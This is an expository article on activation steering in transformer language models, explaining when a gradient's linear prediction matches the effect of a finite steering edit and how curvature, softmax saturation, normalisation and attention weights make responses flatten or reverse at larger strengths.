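# When a gradient predicts the effect of a finite activation-steering edit, and when saturation breaks the prediction

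## Steering edits, response curves and the linear prediction

Activation steering changes what a language model does without retraining it. While the model processes a prompt, the user alters some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), usually by adding a fixed vector to them or by scaling one component's output up or down. The user has to choose which activation to edit, in which direction and by how much, and testing every combination takes a lot of computation. Instead, the user can compute a gradient once on the unedited model, which gives the rate at which the output starts to change under each possible edit. Multiplying that rate by the size of the edit gives a prediction of the edit's effect. The prediction is exact for a vanishingly small edit, but it can be far off for the larger edits that people use in practice.

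### What the edits act on

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Each layer then adds its output to that vector, producing a running total that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing itself, but every later layer reads from it, so an edit to the stream can affect all the layers that follow. Attention heads write to the stream by moving information from one token's position to another's. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. MLP layers, which consist of individual neurons, do further processing at each position.

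After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

### Adding and scaling

The most common edit is additive. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write it as h → h + αv, where h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A standard choice for v is the difference of means, which is the average activation over prompts that show the wanted trait minus the average over prompts that do not. α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of v, because doubling v and halving α gives the same edit.

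A scaling edit multiplies an activation a by 1 + α. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du et al., 2024) uses such edits to shift a model between a right and a wrong answer, such as "Italy" and "France" after the prompt "Rome is in". The method learns one multiplier per location, whereas an additive method learns a whole vector. With one edit per layer at each token of a 19-token prompt, GPT2-XL requires 912 multipliers, compared with 1,459,200 numbers for the vectors.

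The two edits look different but obey the same mathematics, because

(1 + α)a = a + αa.

Scaling an activation by 1 + α is an additive edit whose vector is the activation itself, so its direction changes from prompt to prompt, whereas a steering vector is fixed. At α = −1 the edit deletes the component. An attention head's output is one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so scaling the head adds α times that term to the stream.

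### The response curve and its slope

Let M be some number read off the model's output, such as how strongly it prefers one answer to another. The response curve is M plotted against steering strength, F(α) = M(h + αv). Its derivative at α = 0 is the local slope. By the chain rule,

- for an additive edit, F′(0) = ∇M · v, the gradient of M with respect to h, multiplied entry by entry with the steering vector and summed;
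- for a scaling edit, F′(0) = ∇M · a, the gradient times the activation.

Where the user adds v at several token positions at once, the local slope is the sum of the slopes at each position.

The linear prediction, αF′(0), is the steering strength α times the local slope at zero. It extends the tangent at zero to strength α. The endpoint, F(α), is the model's actual output at that strength, and the measured change is F(α) − F(0). The actual-to-linear ratio is the measured change divided by the linear prediction, and it equals 1 when the prediction is exact.

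Suppose a response curve has a local slope of 0.4 and the edit has strength 5. The linear prediction is a gain of 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. If running the edited model gives a gain of 1.3, the edit produced 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65, or about two thirds, of the predicted gain. If the unedited output was 1.0, the edited output is 2.3 instead of the predicted 3.0.

A ratio above 1 means the edit did more than forecast, and a negative ratio means it moved the output in the direction opposite to the forecast. But one ratio describes only one endpoint. A gain of 1.3 at strength 5 could come from a curve that bent gently all the way or from one that reached 1.8 at strength 3 and has been falling since. The difference matters when deciding whether to raise the strength further. The ratio is also a poor guide when the local slope is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny forecast turns a modest error into a huge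 number.

### What goes on the vertical axis

Researchers use several output measures, and any slope or ratio is specific to the measure used. The logit difference is the logit of one token minus that of a rival, say "Italy" minus "France". It equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, because the softmax normalising term cancels. Nanda favours it in *Attribution Patching*, partly because it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream. The log-probability of a single token is easy to interpret, but Nanda also points out that it can mislead. If the model overwhelmingly favours "Rome", an edit that merely damages that preference raises the log-probability of every other city.

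Most readers care about probability, which behaves quite differently from logits. Adding 2 to one token's logit, with the others unchanged, raises its probability from 50 percent to 88 percent, but from 0.1 percent only to 0.7 percent. Choosing probability or logit difference as the measure can change the result of an experiment. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) edited MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name stood out much more under probability than under logit difference, with a ratio of 4.33 against 1.22 for one way of corrupting the prompt. The actual-to-linear ratio also depends on the measure, because of the shape of the softmax.

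Another measure is judged behaviour, where a person or another model reads the steered text and scores it for, say, politeness or refusal. Steering studies have plotted all of these measures against α. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Turner and colleagues looked at next-token probabilities, Tan and colleagues at logit differences, and Chen and colleagues at how far the model expressed a trait. Judged behaviour is usually what the user wants, and it is the hardest to predict with a gradient. Generating text involves picking discrete tokens, so an ordinary backward pass cannot run from the judge's score back to the activation. In practice the gradient has to come from a stand-in such as a logit difference, and any mismatch between the stand-in and the behaviour is a further source of error besides the linear approximation.

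### Why people want the forecast

Estimating the effects of many edits with gradients takes less compute than testing each edit exactly. An exact test runs the model with the edit in place, which takes one forward pass for every combination of edit, strength and prompt. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes and computes the gradient at every activation in the model. After that, estimating the effect of a candidate edit takes only a multiplication and a sum.

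Suppose a user has 1,000 candidate vectors, 5 strengths and 100 prompts. Exact testing takes 500,000 forward passes. The gradient method takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt, equivalent to about 300 forward passes in all, and uses the same slope for every strength.

The gap widens as the edits become finer. Nanda estimated a speedup of about 30,000 times for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, because testing 1,200 heads at 100 positions takes 120,000 separate runs, while the gradient method takes the equivalent of about four. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, which is too many to test one at a time.

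Few researchers propose to rely on the gradient alone. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute size of the gradient estimate, then measure their exact effects from the top of the list down. Nanda notes that underrating a component is a much more serious mistake here than overrating it, because an underrated component may never be tested, whereas an overrated one wastes only a single forward pass.

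### Patching as steering at strength 1

Much of the evidence on how well gradients predict the effects of finite edits comes from activation patching, a related technique for finding which parts of a model matter for a given behaviour. It replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the exact change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving an activation, and writing it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model's output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark.

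Attribution patching estimates the same change without replacing the activation, by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended this to the connections between components and scored them all with two forward passes and one backward pass.

Let a be the activation, a′ its value on the other input, and δ = a′ − a. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines the exact effect as M(a + δ) − M(a) and the estimate as ∇M · δ. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) connects this to steering by treating the patch as a shift tδ of adjustable size t. With F(t) = M(a + tδ), the exact effect is F(1) − F(0) and the gradient estimate is F′(0). The full patch is an additive edit with v = δ and α = 1. Activation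 patching gives the measured change, attribution patching gives the linear prediction, and the difference between them is the error a steering user would face along δ.

The correspondence between patching and steering has limits. A patch ends at an activation that the model produces on some input, and Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the patched output typically lies between the outputs of the two unpatched runs. A steering edit need not end at such an activation, and the user can keep raising α. Kramár and colleagues' definition of patching excludes replacements that the model never produces by itself, such as setting an activation to zero, which is what the scaling edit does at α = −1. A patching study also yields only one point on each response curve, so it can show that the forecast was wrong at strength 1 but not how the curve behaves at smaller or larger strengths.

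### Size, sign and order

"Is the gradient accurate?" is too vague a question, because a forecast can be right in one respect and wrong in another. It may or may not get the size of the effect right, which means a ratio near 1. It may get the sign right, so that the output moves in the forecast direction, whatever the distance. And it may put competing edits in the right order, so that the edit with the largest linear prediction also has the largest measured effect. Here are four invented edits:

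| Edit | Linear prediction | Measured change | Actual-to-linear ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.50 |

The forecast gets every size and one sign wrong, but it ranks the four edits correctly. A user could rely on it to pick A as the best edit, but A would fall well short of a target gain of 2.0. The ranking is correct here because the ratios of A, B and C are fairly close together while their predictions are far apart. If B had a ratio of 1.25, it would have beaten A, even with both signs still predicted correctly.

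In real models, gradient estimates can also rank components fairly well while badly misjudging the size of their effects. Zhang and Wang compared gradient estimates for attention heads with exact patching. On a factual-recall task in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the average error on the five most important components was 51.7 percent of the full range of true effects. But Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when they agree completely, was 0.72, which means about 86 percent of pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties. This was the highest τ they report. The lowest was 0.35, on Pythia-410M, which corresponds to about 68 percent.

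A ranking can score well on Kendall's τ and still misplace an important edit, because τ counts every pair of heads equally, including pairs that do almost nothing. In GPT-2, on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, Zhang and Wang found that the gradient recovered 95 percent of the 20 most important heads. But one head had a ratio of 4.4, meaning that its effect under exact patching was 4.4 times the gradient's estimate. The gradient ranked it 27th instead of 7th, so anyone testing only the gradient's top 20 would have missed it. Zhang and colleagues found that their corrected estimates were closer to the truth on average but not necessarily better at picking out the ten largest effects.

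The rank correlations reported in the patching literature are limited evidence that a gradient predicts the sign of an effect. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as an absolute value, and Syed and colleagues score connections by the absolute size of the estimate. This is reasonable for finding the parts of a model that matter, since a component that suppresses the right answer is as interesting as one that promotes it. But a steering user has to choose between adding v and subtracting it, and a ranking by absolute size can be perfectly accurate even if the top-ranked edit pushes the model the wrong way.

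## What the slope and curvature at zero can guarantee

The local slope describes the response curve only at the unedited model. The second and third derivatives there describe how the curve begins to bend, and a user can compute them without running the edited model. They help predict whether a moderate edit will fall short of the linear prediction or exceed it. They can't guarantee this, because a curve that starts out nearly straight can still bend sharply before the edit reaches its intended strength.

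### How curvature changes the forecast

From here on, a stands for the local slope F′(0) rather than for an activation. Let b be the curvature F″(0) and c the third derivative F‴(0). A Taylor expansion approximates the change in output as

F(α) − F(0) ≈ aα + bα²/2 + cα³/6.

The first term is the linear prediction. Dividing the whole expression by it gives the actual-to-linear ratio:

ratio ≈ 1 + bα/(2a) + cα²/(6a).

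At small strengths, the term with b is the larger correction unless b is close to zero. For positive α, the edit then changes the output by less than forecast when a and b have opposite signs, and by more when they have the same sign.

The edit in the earlier example had a local slope of 0.4 and gained 1.3 at strength 5 instead of the predicted 2.0. If its curve is exactly quadratic, b must be −0.056. If the user subtracts the vector instead (α = −5), the linear prediction becomes −2.0, but the quadratic term is still −0.7 because it depends on α². The output therefore falls by 2.7, and the ratio of actual to predicted change is 1.35. As long as the quadratic term dominates the correction, a vector that falls short of the linear prediction when added will exceed it when subtracted. The cubic term changes sign along with the linear term, so it shifts the ratio by the same amount whether the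 vector is added or subtracted.

In terms of the activation, b = vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the output measure M. A Hessian-vector product computes Hv without building H, and adding bα²/2 to the linear prediction gives a second-order forecast. This requires M to be differentiable. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), a study of curvature in steering, uses the negative log-probability of one target token at the first generated position, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. With a loss like this, a helpful edit has a negative slope, so positive curvature means the loss falls less than linearly predicted.

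When a user combines edits, the slope is the sum of the individual slopes, but the curvature also depends on how the edits interact. For edits u and v, the combined curvature is uᵀHu + vᵀHv + 2uᵀHv, where the last term measures the interaction. Adding one vector at several token positions creates the same kind of interaction. Two edits that each have a nearly straight response curve can therefore have a strongly bent one when combined.

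### A bound on the error

Suppose the user knows that the absolute curvature never exceeds some number K at any strength between 0 and α. Taylor's theorem then limits the error of the linear prediction:

|F(α) − F(0) − aα| ≤ Kα²/2.

Dividing the error bound by the size of the linear prediction shows that the ratio of the true effect to the prediction lies within K|α|/(2|a|) of 1. With a = 1 and K = 0.5, the true effect is within 10 percent of the prediction up to strength 0.4. The prediction has the right sign at every strength below 2|a|/K, which is 4 here, so the sign is guaranteed over a range ten times as long as the 10 percent accuracy.

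The bound can also guarantee which of two edits has the larger effect, if their forecasts differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. If the forecasts are 2.0 and 1.2 and each error is at most 0.3, the first edit's effect is at least 1.7 and the second's is at most 1.5. If each error could be as large as 0.5, the bound would not guarantee the order, although the forecast order might still be correct.

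K is hard to find. It has to bound the curvature all the way from zero to α, so the curvature at zero is not enough, and checking ten strengths leaves gaps between them. A user could instead compute a bound from the model's weights, layer by layer. That calculation has to assume that every layer amplifies the edit as much as possible, and these worst-case factors multiply across layers. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive such a layer-by-layer bound for a related quantity, the unevenness of the curvature across directions. They note that it ignores cancellations between layers.

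A global bound also has to cover every direction, including those the user does not intend to steer in. Wang and colleagues computed a matrix for GPT-2 Small that gives, for any direction in the residual stream, the curvature of the divergence between the edited and unedited predictions. Its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred of 768 directions. A limit on edit size set by the most curved direction can therefore be far too strict for a given steering vector, and may exclude every useful edit.

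Some analyses avoid the problem by assuming less or by leaving out the constant. In an appendix, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) requires bounded higher derivatives only along the paths the activations take. This keeps the error from growing without limit across layers, but it does not give a numerical bound. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small activation edits with small weight changes and writes the leftover error as O(‖Δh‖²), where Δh is the edit. Halving a sufficiently small edit therefore cuts the bound on the error to a quarter, but without the constant, a user cannot tell whether strength 5 counts as small.

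### A radius from three derivatives

Since K is so hard to find, a cheaper approach is to ask where the second- and third-order terms become large compared with the linear one. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives a formula for that strength. The user chooses a tolerance τ, such as 0.5, and looks for the positive strength at which the two higher terms have a combined magnitude of τ times the linear term:

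|b|α²/2 + |c|α³/6 = τ|a|α.

Dividing by α leaves a quadratic equation, whose positive solution is

α = (3/|c|)(−|b|/2 + √(b²/4 + (2/3)|c|τ|a|)).

For a = 1, b = −0.5, c = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, the expression under the root is 0.0625 + 0.1 = 0.1625, and its square root is about 0.403. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.153, and multiplying by 3/0.3 = 10 gives a radius of about 1.53. Tightening the tolerance τ to 0.1 reduces the radius to about 0.37. If c is zero, the formula reduces to 2τ|a|/|b|, which is the earlier error bound with |b| in place of K.

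According to *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, each of the three derivatives takes about one pass of automatic differentiation, so it is practical to compute the radius for every candidate direction. The radius depends only on these derivatives, not on how the user found the direction. It correlated with the measured linear range in the eight models the paper tested.

The formula is cautious because it adds the magnitudes of the two higher terms even when they partly cancel. In the worked example, b is negative and c is positive. At strength 1.53, the quadratic term subtracts 38 percent of the forecast and the cubic term adds back 12 percent, so the ratio is 0.73, above the minimum of 0.5 that the tolerance allows. If the curve is exactly cubic, the ratio never falls below 0.69, and the error first reaches half the forecast at a strength of about 6.5, more than four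 times the radius. With c = −0.3, the radius would be the same, but the two terms would reinforce each other and the ratio at 1.53 would be exactly 0.5.

That caution applies only to the cubic approximation. According to the post, the radius does not bound terms beyond the cubic, and these can be large. Adding −0.25α⁴ to the example curve leaves the slope, curvature and third derivative at zero unchanged, so the formula still gives a radius of 1.53. At that strength, the output changes by about −0.25 while the linear prediction is a gain of 1.53, so the prediction has the wrong sign even though the edit is within the radius.

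Ruling this out would require a limit on the fourth derivative over the whole range, which is as hard to obtain as K. The radius is best used as a warning. If the planned strength is far outside it, the local derivatives give no reason to trust the linear prediction. A strength inside the radius passes a test that takes little compute, but the user still has to run the edited model to know the effect.

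### Peaks and reversed rankings

A curve with only a linear and a quadratic term is the simplest case in which pushing harder eventually backfires. Suppose a is positive and b is negative. The slope at strength α is a + bα, which reaches zero at

α = −a/b.

The gain at this peak is a²/(2|b|), which is half the linear prediction of a²/|b| for any values of a and b. At twice the peak strength the gain is back to zero, and beyond that the edit does the opposite of what the user wanted.

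For the edit with slope 0.4 and curvature −0.056, the gain peaks at about 1.43, at a strength of about 7.1. The gain is already 1.3 at strength 5, so increasing the strength can add only another 0.13. Between strengths 5 and 7.1, the linear prediction rises from 2.0 to 2.9.

A real curve can have a ratio below one half without having passed a peak. The curve 1 − e^(−α) has a slope of 1 and a curvature of −1 at zero, so the quadratic approximation puts a peak at strength 1. The actual curve keeps rising towards 1, yet its ratio at strength 5 is only about 0.2. For the cubic curve with a = 1, b = −0.5 and c = 0.3, the quadratic approximation gives a false peak at strength 2, because the cubic term keeps the actual curve rising.

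Curvature can also reverse the order of two edits. Suppose that at strength α, the first edit changes the output by 2α − α² and the second by α − 0.1α². The first has twice the slope at zero, so a gradient ranking puts it first at every positive strength, but the second gives the higher output once α exceeds 10/9.

| Strength | First edit: forecast | First edit: actual | Second edit: forecast | Second edit: actual |
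|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 10.0 | −15.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The curves cross where 2α − α² = α − 0.1α², at α = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The second edit's curve is higher at every strength beyond that. It also has the higher peak, 2.5 at strength 5 compared with 1 at strength 1, so a user who could tune each edit's strength separately would prefer the second edit even though its slope at zero is half as large.

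The lengths of the two steering vectors affect the strength at which the curves cross, but not the heights of their peaks. For quadratic curves with slope a and curvature b at zero, the best attainable gain is proportional to a²/|b|, so doubling the slope increases it as much as dividing the curvature by four. Ranking edits by slope instead shows which one works best when all the strengths are very small.

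### Formal bounds in recent papers

Several recent papers include error bounds for steering. They rest on the same mathematics but limit different quantities.

The theorem closest to the linear prediction is in an appendix to *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering methods. For an additive edit αv, it bounds the linear prediction's error for any differentiable output score by ½Mα²‖v‖². Here M is a constant (not the output measure) that bounds the operator norm of the score's Hessian, which is the largest absolute curvature along any unit direction, throughout a convex region containing both the unedited and edited activations. The theorem assumes that the score is twice continuously differentiable in that region, and it covers a single edit at one position in one context.

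Cai and colleagues use this result to study the direction that raises a target score fastest while leaving a measure of general performance unchanged to first order. By the simple bound above, an edit of length B in that direction must raise the target score if MB is less than twice the slope per unit length. Curvature can still change the measure of general performance at a finite strength, even though its slope at zero is zero.

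The benchmark's main results measure how well steered models perform their tasks, so they do not test the theorem. The strengths used suggest that such a test would be demanding. For instruction following, tool use and safety, most methods that edit the residual stream used vectors between 0.5 and 2.5 times as long as the activation. Going from the shortest to the longest multiplies the linear term by 5 and the error bound by 25, even if M stays the same. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds can become vacuous far from the starting point, and that estimating the Hessian at individual points does not establish M. They recommend testing a range of strengths.

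*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) bounds an error at an earlier stage. The method uses adapters, which are small sets of weight changes trained to make a model show a particular behaviour, and multiplies each one by a strength. The steering vector is the derivative of a hidden activation with respect to that strength. The error is the difference between the activation that the adapters would produce and its linear approximation. It is at most half the squared length of the vector of strengths, times the sum over all hidden dimensions of the largest Hessian norm between zero and the chosen strengths.

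This bound assumes bounded curvature along that line, and it is loose because it sums the errors across dimensions. If the errors are similar in size in every dimension, the sum overstates the length of the error vector by a factor of the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 64 for a model with 4,096. The method also introduces a second error by using the average derivative, since the derivative varies from prompt to prompt. A small remainder at the hidden layer does not show that the final output responds linearly, because the later layers still have to process the edit.

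Kunda and colleagues tested the idea indirectly, by combining adapters with a method trained to penalise curvature. They steered three models towards heavy use of analogies, bullet points and archaic language, separately and together, and used a classifier to judge whether the outputs showed each behaviour. The average success rate was 46.4 percent with the new method and 42.6 percent with a simpler combination of the adapters. The improvement was 9.3 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B but only 0.2 on Gemma-4-E2B. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because the new method also trains extra matrices to match the adapters' output distributions, so lower curvature may not be the cause of the improvement. Success rates also don't show whether the remainder came close to its bound.

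FishBack contains a critical radius that looks similar to the one built from a, b and c but has a different purpose. The method searches for a direction that changes a chosen concept, such as "run" becoming "runs", while disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible. It measures the disturbance by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. This divergence is zero for the unedited model and is never negative, so its slope at zero is zero and a linear approximation would always predict no change. The quadratic term is the first useful one, and the radius marks where the remaining error may become large compared with that term.

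For an edit δh, the remaining error is at most a fraction η of the quadratic term when

‖δh‖ ≤ min{r₀, ηm/(2C)}.

Here m is the smallest curvature in the subspace the method searches for a direction. For edits no longer than r₀, C bounds the ratio of the third-order error to the cube of the edit's length. The theorem assumes that m is positive and that C is known. Because the radius depends on the smallest curvature and the largest third-order error, it is very short when curvature is as uneven as Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

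Wang and colleagues checked the radius on a synthetic softmax model, where they could compute the radius and the best direction exactly. Across three model sizes with 300 cases each, the median edit was between 82 and 1,183 times longer than the radius. Yet the direction from the quadratic model still had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the exact best direction, where 1 means identical. They conclude that the radius determines how accurately the quadratic model predicts the amount of divergence, and that the direction can remain useful far beyond the radius.

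In real language models, they compared steering methods but did not test the radius. They divided each edit into 30 steps instead of relying on a single calculation at zero. On GPT-2 Small, they recomputed the derivatives exactly at every step. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, they kept the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives from the edited layer to the final one, fixed at its starting value and updated the rest. Re-estimating the Jacobian at each step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, which they attribute to errors in the repeated estimates.

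## Why responses flatten or turn down at large strengths

The slope and curvature at zero describe how a response curve starts to bend, but not why. Some of the transformer operations that bend it are simple enough to work out by hand, including the output softmax, the normalisation layers that rescale the residual stream, and the softmax inside each attention head.

### The output softmax

Take a model that chooses between two tokens and gives the wanted one a probability of 0.1. Suppose each unit of steering strength raises the wanted token's logit by 1 and leaves the other logit alone. The logit difference is then a straight line, but the probability is

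p(α) = 0.1e^α / (0.9 + 0.1e^α).

At α = 0 the probability has a slope of p(1 − p) = 0.09 and the log-probability has a slope of 1 − p = 0.9. Each measure has its own actual-to-linear ratio:

| Strength | Probability reached | Ratio for probability | Ratio for log-probability | Ratio for logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.47 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 2.11 | 0.60 | 1 |
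| 8 | 0.997 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 1 |

At strength 4, the edit's effect is more than twice the gradient's prediction when measured in probability, but only 60 percent of the prediction when measured in log-probability.

The probability curve is S-shaped and steepest at 0.5. Starting from 0.1, the slope first increases, so the probability rises more than forecast. The ratio of actual to forecast change stays above 1 until just before strength 10, where the forecast rise approaches 0.9, and the probability cannot rise by more than that. A token that starts at 0.9 has the same initial slope, 0.09, but is already past the steepest point, so its ratio is 0.67 at strength 1 and 0.27 at strength 4. The log-probability's curvature, −p(1 − p), is negative everywhere, so the log-probability rises less than forecast at every positive strength.

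For a single prompt with two tokens, all three measures rise together, so they agree on which edit works best. They can disagree when averaged over prompts. Suppose the wanted token starts with probability 0.5 on one prompt and 0.01 on another. Edit X raises its logit by 2 on the first prompt only, and edit Y raises it by 3 on the second prompt only. Y has the higher average logit gain (1.5 against 1), but X has the higher average probability gain (0.19 against 0.08).

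The curve for judged behaviour has another flat stretch at the start. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the probability of a concept's tokens can change while those tokens are still too rare to appear in sampled text, so the judged score hardly changes.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures the effects of its interventions with a logit difference, which avoids the nonlinearity of the output softmax. A logit difference may still respond nonlinearly, even to an edit of the last residual stream, because the final normalisation comes after the edit and Gemma-2 also caps its logits.

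### Normalisation layers

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of an activation's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm does the same but skips the mean. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that only the division is nonlinear, since the other steps fold into neighbouring weights. The division happens many times in one forward pass. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, for example, all apply RMSNorm before every attention and MLP block (*Angular Steering*, 2025).

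A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the activation be h = (10, 0), the steering vector v = (0, 1), and the output the sum of the two entries after dividing by the activation's length. Then

F(α) = (10 + α) / √(100 + α²).

The output starts at 1 with a slope of 0.1.

| Strength | Linear forecast of output | Actual output | Actual-to-linear ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.34 | 0.68 |
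| 10 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 1.21 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 1.09 | 0.01 |

The output peaks at strength 10 and then falls back towards 1, so normalisation alone can make the output rise and then decline. Strengths 5 and 20 give the same output. The quadratic approximation, which has a curvature of −0.01 at zero, correctly places the peak at strength 10 but predicts a gain of 0.5 there instead of 0.41.

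Once the length is fixed, adding a vector only rotates the activation, and *Angular Steering* notes that this rotation is always less than 180 degrees. In the example, the activation has turned by 27 degrees at strength 5, 45 degrees at strength 10 and 63 degrees at strength 20, and it never reaches 90. The output reads the activation along (1, 1), so it peaks at strength 10, when the activation points in that direction, and falls as larger strengths turn the activation past it. If the output read only the second entry, which is the steering direction, it would equal α/√(100 + α²) at strength α, which flattens towards 1 and never declines.

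The output can have zero slope in the direction of an edit. Adding v = (1, 0) to the same activation lengthens it without turning it, so the normalised output stays at 1. But subtracting more than 10 units of v reverses the activation and changes the output from 1 to −1. The gradient predicts no change in either case. Baroni and colleagues describe this as a source of error in attribution patching, because derivatives vanish when the patch points along the residual stream.

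Whether a strength is large depends on the length of the activation. In the example, the response peaks where the edit is as long as the activation, so an activation ten times as long would move the peak to strength 100. Residual streams differ so much in length between layers and models that a fixed α could be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the edit's length as a fraction of the current activation's length and tests fractions from 0 to 1.

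Real models provide some evidence that normalisation limits steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that they worked less well at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. Performance largely recovered when the vector was instead trained to act just after the normalisation at the input of layer 25. This locates the loss at one normalisation step in one model, but does not show how the loss depends on steering strength.

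Baroni and colleagues isolated the effect of the final LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small by deleting each attention head's output from the last residual stream. They compared the exact effect on the correct token's logit with a common approximation that keeps LayerNorm's division factor at its unedited value. The approximation's average error was 49 percent of the average effect size, and it was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. This shows that removing a single head can change the division factor enough to matter. However, 49 percent is not the error of the linear prediction, because a full gradient includes the first-order change in the factor.

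But normalisation may not be the main reason gradient predictions fail. Baroni and colleagues also ran attribution patching on the residual stream before each block, using 480 prompts that ask which of two people receives an object. Removing LayerNorm from the model did not make the gradient estimates more accurate, so they conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities. However, the patched activations came from ordinary prompts, so their lengths were probably close to normal. Normalisation may matter more for a steering edit that doubles the activation's length.

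Growth in the activation's length cannot be the only cause of damage to the model's general language ability at high strengths. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the change in an activation's length from the change in its angle. In one additive method, the length grew only mildly at low and moderate strengths and more at high ones. Yet at high strengths, methods that held the length fixed could do more damage than the additive method.

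### Attention weights that open or fill up

An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing its key with a query from the current token. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head reads information from each token in proportion to its weight. Kramár and colleagues observe that when only one token's key changes, that token's weight follows the same S-shaped curve as the probability in the two-token example.

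Suppose an edit raises one position's attention score by 6. If its attention weight starts at 0.01, the weight rises to 0.80, while the gradient predicts 0.07. The actual change is about 13 times the predicted change. If the weight starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.998, while the gradient predicts 2.04, which is impossible because a weight can't exceed 1. Here the actual change is only 0.28 times the predicted change. The response is nearly flat at a weight of 0.99, as it is at 0.01. Lowering the score by 6 from there reduces the weight to 0.20, but the gradient predicts 0.93.

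A head that looks inactive in the unedited model can therefore have a large effect after a finite edit. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important queries and keys that gradients miss belong to such heads. They recompute the attention weights exactly with the new query or key, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes. The method corrects the error at the edited head's softmax, but still treats everything after it as linear.

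When two positions carry the same information, each can hide the other's importance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair. Suppose two such positions have attention weights of 0.49 each, and the remaining 0.02 goes to positions that carry nothing useful. The head then outputs 0.98 of the full signal. Lowering the first position's score by 6 reduces this only to 0.96, because the second position takes over most of the weight. Lowering both scores by 6 reduces it to 0.11, while the gradient predicts 0.86. A steering edit that adds the same vector at every token can easily change both scores at once. The paper's method flattens the attention softmax during the backward pass to bring the gradient closer to the effect of changing several scores together.

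Training can find directions that work through attention in this way. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching a model's whole state at some location with patching only one learned direction in it. When training rewarded larger effects, patching the learned direction usually changed the output more than patching the whole state did, even at locations where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the difference came through attention. A steering vector trained for maximum effect could raise some attention weights in the same way.

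The shape of one component's curve is still a poor guide to how the whole model will respond. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of individual MLP neurons' activation functions with the curvature of the final output as those neurons change. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the gradient with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. The hand-worked examples show which shapes are possible, but predicting the shape at a particular location requires information about the rest of the network.

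### A model of steering with an exact solution

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied a language model simple enough that they could calculate its response at every steering strength. Each training context has its own vector, which training can set freely, and a single matrix turns that vector into logits. The model has no layers, attention or normalisation. Its vocabulary is split into concepts of equal size, such as lower-case and upper-case letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other. They also assume that the trained model exactly reproduces the probabilities in its data.

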